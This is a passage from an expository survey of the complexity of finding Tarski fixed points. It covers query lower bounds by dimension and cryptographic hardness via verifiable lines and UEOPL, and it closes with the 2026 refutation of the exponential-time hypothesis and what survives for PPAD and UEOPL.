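| | Dimension after one step from k | First dimension with exponent 3 | Algorithms covered |
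|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* | 4k + 2 | 10 | Deterministic, and randomised without errors |
| *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* | 4k + 1 | 9 | Deterministic |
| Li and colleagues | 4k | 8 | Deterministic, randomised and quantum |
| Zólomy | 3k | 6 | Deterministic |

### Dimensions one to ten

Zólomy's general lower bound has exponent 2 + ⌊log_3(k/2)⌋. This bound and the upper bounds above together settle the exponent for deterministic algorithms in nine of the first ten dimensions.

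| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upper bound | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The five-dimensional case still seems to be open. Batziou and colleagues reviewed the query bounds in November 2026 and cited no result that would settle it. An algorithm that solves Tarski* in four dimensions with log n queries would give one that solves the five-dimensional case with (log n)² queries, and four is the first dimension where the candidates can split two against two. Six and seven dimensions are also open for randomised algorithms. Zólomy expects the six-dimensional bound to extend to them but does not prove it.

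The lower bound on the exponent is 3 and the upper bound is 4 in dimensions 11 to 17, and the two agree again, at 4, in dimensions 18 to 22. After that the gap gradually widens, because the lower bound grows like the base-three logarithm of the dimension k and the upper bound like the base-two logarithm.

### When the dimension grows with log n

In any fixed dimension, 5^k is a constant, though it is already about ten million for k = 10. In the applications, k and log n both grow with the input, and 5^k becomes the largest factor in the bound. With k = log n = 100, 5^k is about 10^70, while (log n)^7 is only 10^14. The simplest algorithm, which climbs from the bottom corner, takes at most k(n − 1) steps, or about 10^32, so its guarantee here is far better than that of the newest algorithm. The factor 5^k exceeds n whenever k is more than about 0.43 log n.

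The lower bound in this range is log n raised to a power proportional to log k. If k and log n both equal m, this is m^(c log m) for some constant c > 0, which is quasi-polynomial in m. So no algorithm that only queries the map can be polynomial in k and log n, and Li and colleagues showed that this holds for quantum algorithms too. Of the algorithms above, climbing guarantees the best upper bound in this case, about m · 2^m, which is exponential in m and still leaves a gap from the lower bound.

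Li and colleagues show that on grids with even more dimensions compared with their side length, where k is larger than some fixed power of n, the number of queries is at least k times another, smaller power of n. For example, when k > n^(2/203), the bound is on the order of k · n^0.0072. The exponent is tiny, but the bound means that k times a fixed power of log n queries are not enough on such grids.

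### Brouwer maps and contractions

Monotone maps lie between two other kinds of map whose query complexity is better understood. The table compares how the number of queries grows with log n or, for continuous maps, with the number of digits of accuracy.

| | Fixed dimension, at least 2 | Dimension grows with log n |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer maps | Exponential | Exponential |
| Monotone maps | Polynomial | At least quasi-polynomial, at most exponential |
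| Contraction maps | Polynomial | Polynomial |

In two dimensions, the number of queries grows in proportion to n for Brouwer fixed points and to (log n)² for Tarski fixed points. With 100 bits per coordinate, n is about 10^30 and (log n)² is 10^4. A Brouwer map's only fixed point can be at the end of a long path, and queries far from the path give no information about where it ends. Fixed points of a monotone map are easier to find because, once a query finds a point whose image lies above it, a smaller grid must contain a fixed point.

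A query gives even more information when f is a contraction. If p is the fixed point, then f(x) is closer to p than x is, so a query at x rules out every point that is at least as close to x as to f(x). The known algorithms choose x so that each answer removes a large share of the remaining points. This approach fails for monotone maps. According to *The Mystery Deepens*, learning that f raises the first coordinate of (4,5) does not rule out any point as a solution of Tarski*, so the paper's algorithm keeps a set that must contain a solution instead of the set of all possible solutions.

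The polynomial bound for contractions holds for all the usual ways of measuring distance, but it also counts only queries, and a polynomial running time is so far known only for Euclidean distance. For maps that are both monotone and contracting when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, Batziou, Fearnley and others found an algorithm that uses O((log(1/ε))^⌈k/3⌉) queries and takes polynomial time for each step. Condon's games give maps of this kind once they are altered so that Max loses with a tiny probability before each move. The quasi-polynomial lower bound is for monotone maps in general, so it does not show that these games need many queries.

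## Time lower bounds from cryptography, for PPAD and for Tarski

The quasi-polynomial query bound for Tarski fixed points does not apply to an algorithm that can read the circuit. Nobody can currently prove that such an algorithm must be slow, because a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Assuming P ≠ NP does not obviously help, since a total search problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

Researchers have therefore turned to the assumptions behind cryptography. Encryption only works if a fast program can generate problems that nobody else can solve, so cryptographers have a stock of problems that have withstood years of attack. If a fast program can turn such a problem into an instance of End-of-the-Line, then a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would break the cryptography. This construction generates hard instances if the cryptographic assumption is true, whereas PPAD-completeness alone leaves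 open the possibility that all of PPAD is easy.

### A line that is easy to check and hard to reverse

Most of these constructions use the sink-of-verifiable-line problem, or SVL. Its input is a starting node v_0, a length L, a circuit S that computes the next node, and a verifier circuit W. W(v, i) is 1 if v is the node that S reaches from v_0 after exactly i steps, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the node reached after L steps. Applying S repeatedly always works, but L can be exponential in the size of the circuits.

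Squaring modulo 77 gives a small example. Starting from 2, the line is 2 → 4 → 16 → 25, since 16² = 256 leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. End-of-the-Line also requires a circuit that computes the previous node, which here means taking square roots. For a large modulus, that is as hard as factoring the modulus. Also, both 2 and 9 lead to 4, since 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4, but End-of-the-Line allows only one edge into each node.

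Recording all the earlier values in each node would make the walk reversible, but the nodes would become exponentially long. In 2015, Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen instead used a technique of Bennett's that stores only a few values at a time. We can picture each stored value as a pebble at its position on the line. We may place or remove a pebble at position i only while there is one at position i − 1, and the start always counts as having one. Two pebbles are enough to reach position 3.

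| Move | Positions with pebbles | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None |
| Place a pebble at 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Place a pebble at 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 16 |
| Remove the pebble at 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Place a pebble at 3 | 2, 3 | 16, 25 |

Each row is a node of a new graph, and each move is an edge. To go back from the fourth row to the third, a program has to recover the value 4. It cannot easily compute 4 from 16, but it can get 4 by squaring the starting value 2. Because of the rule about position i − 1, a program can undo every move by running S forwards.

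To reach position 7 with three pebbles, we use two to reach position 3, which takes four moves, and place the third at position 4. We then undo the first four moves, which frees two pebbles, and use them to get from position 4 to position 7. This takes 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 13 moves. In general, b pebbles reach position 2^b − 1 in (3^b − 1)/2 moves. A line with 2^100 − 1 steps needs only 100 pebbles, so the nodes stay short, although the new path has about 2.6 × 10^47 edges.

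The verifier removes false paths. Without it, a node could store a wrong value, such as 5 at position 1. The path through this node would soon break off, because removing that pebble requires that 2² equals 5. The break would be an endpoint, and so a solution, but it would not help find the end of the original line. The new graph therefore isolates every node that stores a value W rejects. The only path left runs from the empty node to one that stores node L.

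In 2017, Hubáček and Yogev added a potential, using a node's place in the schedule of moves, which increases by 1 along every edge. The result is an instance of UEOPL, the class for single lines with a rising potential. Any assumption that makes SVL hard therefore also makes UEOPL and every class that contains it hard, including PPAD and PLS.

### Where hard lines come from

In the construction of Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen, node i is the number i with a signature, a string that nobody can compute without a secret key. The circuit S contains the key. Given i and its signature, S checks the signature and outputs i + 1 with its signature. An algorithm that could find the key in S could sign L directly, without going through the earlier nodes.

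To hide the key, they assume that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This rewrites programs so that, if two equally long programs behave identically, nobody can tell which one a rewritten program came from. They also assume that there are injective one-way functions, which are easy to compute, hard to invert, and never give two inputs the same output. In 2017, Komargodski and Segev replaced obfuscation with a weaker tool, functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else about it.

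From 2019 on, several groups built lines from repeated squaring modulo a number whose factors are secret. Suppose we want to square 2 a hundred times modulo 77. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the exponent matters only modulo (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The exponent is 2^100, which is 16 modulo 60, so the answer is 2^16 modulo 77, which is 9. Without the factors, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another.

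The line also needs a verifier, so each node has to contain a proof that the squarings so far are correct. Suppose the claim is that squaring 2 four times gives 9 modulo 77. In a proof system due to Pietrzak, the prover also gives the halfway value, 16, which splits the claim in two: squaring 2 twice gives 16, and squaring 16 twice gives 9. To merge these claims, we pick a random number, say 3, raise the start and end values of the first claim to that power, and multiply them by the corresponding values of the second. The new start value is 2³ · 16, which leaves a remainder of 51, and the new end value is 16³ · 9, which leaves 58. The merged claim is that squaring 51 twice gives 58, which is correct.

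The merged claim is half as long as the original, so repeated merging eventually produces a claim short enough to check directly. Each halving requires three computations of half the length, two for the original claim and one for the merged claim. A 2022 construction by Bitansky and colleagues therefore turns 2^t squarings into a line of 3^t steps.

A false claim survives the merging only for certain values of the random number. A circuit cannot draw that number at random, so the Fiat–Shamir method computes it by applying a hash function to the claims. False proofs then exist, although they should be hard to find. A relaxed version of SVL therefore also counts as a solution any pair (v, i) that W wrongly accepts. In the UEOPL instance, two different values at the same position count as a violation, and at least one of them must come with a false proof. Solving the instance therefore yields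 either the end of the computation or two values from which one can pick out a false proof.

Later constructions rely on more standard assumptions, several of them about lattices. Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of finding a hidden list of numbers from many linear equations modulo q, where each right-hand side is off by a small error. Jawale and colleagues used it in 2021, assuming that solving it takes at least subexponential time. The 2022 construction makes the weaker assumption that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it also assumes that repeated squaring is hard.

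In 2026, Choudhuri used the short integer solution problem (SIS) without relying on public-key encryption. The task in SIS is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, that satisfy random linear equations modulo q whose right-hand sides are zero. For example, x = y = z = 1 solves the single equation 5x + 9y + 3z = 0 modulo 17. Such solutions seem hard to find when there are hundreds of equations.

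Many of these papers state their results for PPAD, but Batziou and colleagues point out that the results all apply to UEOPL, because both versions of SVL reduce to it. They do not yet establish hardness for Tarski, since nobody has found a polynomial-time reduction from UEOPL to Tarski.

### Random oracles

Fleming and colleagues gave the first proof of PPAD's average-case hardness that does not go through UEOPL. They work in the random oracle model, where every algorithm, including the one that generates the instances, can query the same random function.

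Their problem uses a large hypergraph, a network in which one edge can join many vertices. The random function labels the vertices, and the task is to find an edge whose labels satisfy a certain condition. Yamakawa and Zhandry had used such a hypergraph to separate quantum from ordinary query algorithms. Fleming and colleagues modified it so that a solution always exists but is still hard to find. Every algorithm that makes polynomially many queries fails on the resulting PPAD instances, except with negligible probability.

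Bitansky and Gerichter had already shown that PLS is hard in this model. Pairing a PPAD instance with a PLS instance, and accepting a solution to either, gives the hard EOPL instances described earlier. A random function alone does not make UEOPL hard in this way, because polynomially many queries are enough to solve its instances. But UEOPL becomes hard on average if we also assume that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is hard on average.

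No one knows whether well-studied cryptographic assumptions can replace the random oracle in the proof for PPAD. Nobody has shown from one-way functions alone that any of the standard classes of total search problems is hard, even in the worst case. The new result also does not carry over to Tarski, which is in EOPL but may be easier than the hardest problems in that class.

### From a single line to a monotone map

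Batziou and colleagues found a way to apply the cryptographic results to Tarski without a polynomial-time reduction. Take a UEOPL instance whose potential has p bits. The potential rises at every step, so following the line takes at most 2^p steps. Their reduction to Tarski takes 2^(√p) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is usually more than polynomial but much less than 2^p, so a fast algorithm for Tarski would find the end of the line much faster than following it step by step.

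The reduction goes through one-permutation discrete contraction (OPDC), the UEOPL-complete problem about directions on a grid that Fearnley and Savani used for Super-Unique-Tarski. Fixing every coordinate after the i-th gives an i-slice. In a valid instance, each i-slice has exactly one point whose first i directions are all zero. The next direction at that point shows which way to move coordinate i + 1 to solve the (i + 1)-slice. "One-permutation" refers to the fixed order in which the coordinates become free.

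An OPDC instance thus encodes a binary search in which each step requires another binary search. In an earlier reduction from UEOPL, the last coordinate is a guess at the node halfway along the line. The potential shows whether the guess is right. If it is, the other coordinates encode a search for the end of the second half. Otherwise they encode a search for the end of the first half, and the successor of that end is the true halfway node. Comparing this node with the guess gives the direction for the last coordinate. A line with 2^p nodes needs about p coordinates, because each coordinate halves the length.

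Batziou and colleagues use r checkpoints, spaced evenly along the line, instead of one halfway node. As an example with r = 2, take the line

0 → 7 → 12 → 5 → 9 → 2 → 14 → 3 → 10,

with potentials from 0 to 8. The checkpoints are the nodes with potentials 3 and 6, which are 5 and 14. The last coordinate is now a pair of guesses.

| Guess | First error | Stretch to search | Successor of its end | Direction |
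|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | First checkpoint | 0 → 7 → 12 | 5 | Down, since 8 > 5 |
| (5, 1) | Second checkpoint | 5 → 9 → 2 | 14 | Up, since 1 < 14 |
| (5, 14) | None | 14 → 3 | 10, the end of the line | Zero |

The pairs are ordered lexicographically (by first entry, then by second), so the directions always lead to (5, 14). Each stretch is about 1/(r + 1) as long as the whole line, so about p/log(r + 1) coordinates are enough. Once a stretch has at most 16(r + 1) steps, the program walks along it. However, using more checkpoints makes each coordinate larger, because it must store r nodes, which takes about r·m bits.

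### Keeping the map monotone

To turn this search into a monotone map, Batziou and colleagues adapt the amplification construction from *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, which hides each answer of an outer search at the fixed point of a mirrored inner problem. In the new version, the hidden answers are the OPDC directions. There are again two selectors, a and b, which both stand for a guess. Once the inner problems are at their fixed points, the map works as follows:

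- The new value of a is b + 1 if the direction at b is up, and b otherwise.
- The new value of b is a − 1 if the direction at a is down, and a otherwise.

If a = b, both selectors stay where they are only if the direction is zero, which means the guess is correct. They can also stay where they are if a = b + 1, the direction at b is up and the direction at a is down. The directions at two neighbouring guesses then point towards each other, which cannot happen in a valid OPDC instance, so this fixed point reveals a violation.

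The map is monotone even when the original line has violations, which only produce extra fixed points. The Tarski problem also accepts violations of monotonicity as solutions, and a reduction could have relied on those being hard to find. This map has none, so the lower bounds apply to finding a fixed point of a monotone map.

Each new OPDC coordinate turns a monotone map in k dimensions into one in 4k + 2 dimensions, so the dimension goes from 1 to 6, 26, 106 and so on. It also multiplies the side length by roughly the number of possible guesses, 2^(r·m). For any r from 1 to 2^(p−2), the final grid has the following size, where O(…) hides constant factors:

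- dimension: 2^(O(p/log(r+1)))
- side length: at most 2^(O(r·p·(p+m)/log(r+1)))

The construction takes time polynomial in N and r, times 2^(O(p/log(r+1))). Batziou and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT 6-Astra discovered a very complex direct reduction for lines without violations, and that they simplified it and extended it to lines with violations.

### Choosing the number of checkpoints

More checkpoints lower the dimension but make each coordinate longer. The table shows rough sizes for p = m = 100, taking the dimension as 4^(p/log(r+1)) and ignoring other constants.

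| Checkpoints r | OPDC coordinates | Dimension of the Tarski grid | Bits per coordinate | Bits to write a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^64 |
| 2^10 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 2^50 | 2 | 16 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^18 |

Following the line directly can take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. With one checkpoint, the reduction is useless because writing down a point of the grid takes longer than following the line. With 2^10 checkpoints, a point has only about 10^12 bits.

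In general, if r = 2^s, the dimension is 2^(O(p/s)), and the number of bits per coordinate grows like 2^s, up to polynomial factors. The two exponents balance at s = √p. With r = 2^(√p), rounded suitably, and N at most polynomial in p, the whole reduction takes time 2^(O(√p)), so the Tarski instance it outputs has length M at most 2^(O(√p)) bits.

A polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski would then find the end of the line, or a violation, in time 2^(O(√p)). Batziou and colleagues conjecture that this is impossible. Their weak exponential-time hypothesis for UEOPL states that, for some family of instances whose length is polynomial in p, no algorithm finds a solution in time 2^(O(p^(1−ε))) for any ε > 0, ignoring factors polynomial in N.

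Suppose an algorithm solved Tarski in time M^(O((log M)^(1−ε))), which is 2^(O((log M)^(2−ε))). Since log M is O(√p), the algorithm would solve the UEOPL instance in time 2^(O(p^(1−ε/2))), which contradicts the hypothesis. So if the hypothesis is true, Tarski needs roughly M^(log M) steps.

This does not show that Tarski is UEOPL-hard, because that requires a reduction that takes polynomial time on every instance, and 2^(√p) is not polynomial when p is, for example, a tenth of N. It also does not show PPAD-hardness, since the reduction starts from UEOPL and most PPAD problems are not known to reduce to that class. The conjecture of Dang and colleagues is still open.

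### What each assumption implies

The reduction can nevertheless rule out polynomial-time algorithms for Tarski, because cryptographers can choose the line's length. Let λ be the security parameter, which determines the size of the keys. The circuits have size polynomial in λ, but the line can have length L = 2^((log λ)²), which is more than polynomial. The potential needs on the order of (log λ)² bits, so the factor 2^(O(√p)) is λ^(O(1)), and the reduction takes polynomial time on these instances. With λ = 1,024, for example, the line has 2^100 steps, while 2^(√(log L)) is only 2^10 = 1,024.

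Batziou and colleagues combine their reduction with four constructions of hard lines. The earliest is Komargodski and Segev's, and the 2020 construction by Ephraim and colleagues gives the strongest bound. M is again the length of the Tarski instance.

| Construction | Assumptions | Ruled out for Tarski |
|---|---|---|
| Ephraim and colleagues | Repeated squaring is hard, and a strong form of Fiat–Shamir is secure | Time M^(o(log M)) |
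| Komargodski and Segev | Quasi-polynomially secure private-key functional encryption, and injective one-way functions with strong enough subexponential security | Time 2^(o((log M)^(1+η))) for some η > 0 |
| Bitansky and colleagues, 2022 | LWE and repeated squaring have no polynomial-time algorithms | Polynomial time |
| Choudhuri | SIS has no polynomial-time algorithm even when the solution may have quasi-polynomially large entries, and a planted search problem takes exponential time | Polynomial time |

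Here o(log M) means any function that grows more slowly than log M. In a planted search problem, a program generates a puzzle together with a solution and reveals only the puzzle. All four bounds also apply to randomised algorithms that succeed on every input with probability at least 2/3.

The construction from LWE and squaring requires repeated squaring to be hard for 2^((log λ)²) repetitions, suitably rounded, not just for some number of repetitions. A large quantum computer would break the repeated squaring assumption, because it could factor the modulus with Shor's algorithm and then use the shortcut. But a polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski would have to break at least one assumption in every row.

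### The exponential-time hypothesis for SAT

The weak hypothesis for UEOPL is named after the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with m variables in time 2^(εm). Many lower bounds depended on ETH until October 2026.

OpenAI's preprint refuting the hypothesis is dated 17 October, and the company announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input. The proof has been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

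Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments in time 2^(O(m·log log m/√(log m))), according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The factor log log m/√(log m) tends to zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is still 0.66 when m = 2^100 and 0.13 when m = 2^10,000.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the company's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the kind it studies offers any advantage for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The refutation therefore changes the theory but does not help solve actual formulas.

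Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an assumption that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(m^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because m/√(log m) eventually exceeds m^(1−ε) for every such ε. Most lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold under this assumption, with a slightly smaller exponent.

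### What survives for PPAD and UEOPL

The hypotheses for PPAD and UEOPL are not known to follow from ETH, because nobody has found a suitable reduction from 3-SAT to a total search problem. But a fast algorithm for 3-SAT could still refute them, because End-of-the-Line and the problems in UEOPL reduce to 3-SAT.

PPAD-ETH, the assumption behind Rubinstein's bound for two-player games, allows algorithms for End-of-the-Line with circuits of size N to save polylogarithmic factors in the exponent of 2^N. We can solve End-of-the-Line by writing "x is a solution" as a 3-SAT formula with on the order of N variables and determining x one bit at a time. With the new 3-SAT algorithms, this saves only a factor of about √(log N)/log log N in the exponent. A 3-SAT algorithm that took time 2^(m^(1−ε)) would refute PPAD-ETH, so PPAD-ETH implies the assumption of Stearns and Hunt.

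The hypothesis for UEOPL is safer because its time bound depends on p, the number of bits in the potential, while the formula has to describe the whole circuit. If p = 100 and N = p³ = 1,000,000, even an algorithm that solved the formula in time 2^(N/1,000) would take 2^1,000 steps, while following the line takes at most about 2^100. Batziou and colleagues point out that for this reason the refutation does not directly disprove even the stronger hypothesis that UEOPL has no algorithm running in time 2^(o(p)), ignoring factors polynomial in N. They chose the weaker version as a precaution.

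A similar obstacle arises for some graph problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. For a graph with v vertices, a natural formula needs on the order of v·log v variables. The extra log v factor outweighs the new algorithms' savings, so they do not give subexponential time for these problems.

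Lengthening Ephraim and colleagues' line from 2^((log λ)²) to about 2^(λ^(1/3)) also gives evidence for the hypothesis about UEOPL. Their assumptions then imply the hypothesis and even rule out time 2^(o(p)), again apart from factors polynomial in N. However, this requires the Fiat–Shamir method to be secure for proofs with about λ^(1/3)/log λ rounds, whereas the bound in the table needs only about log λ rounds.
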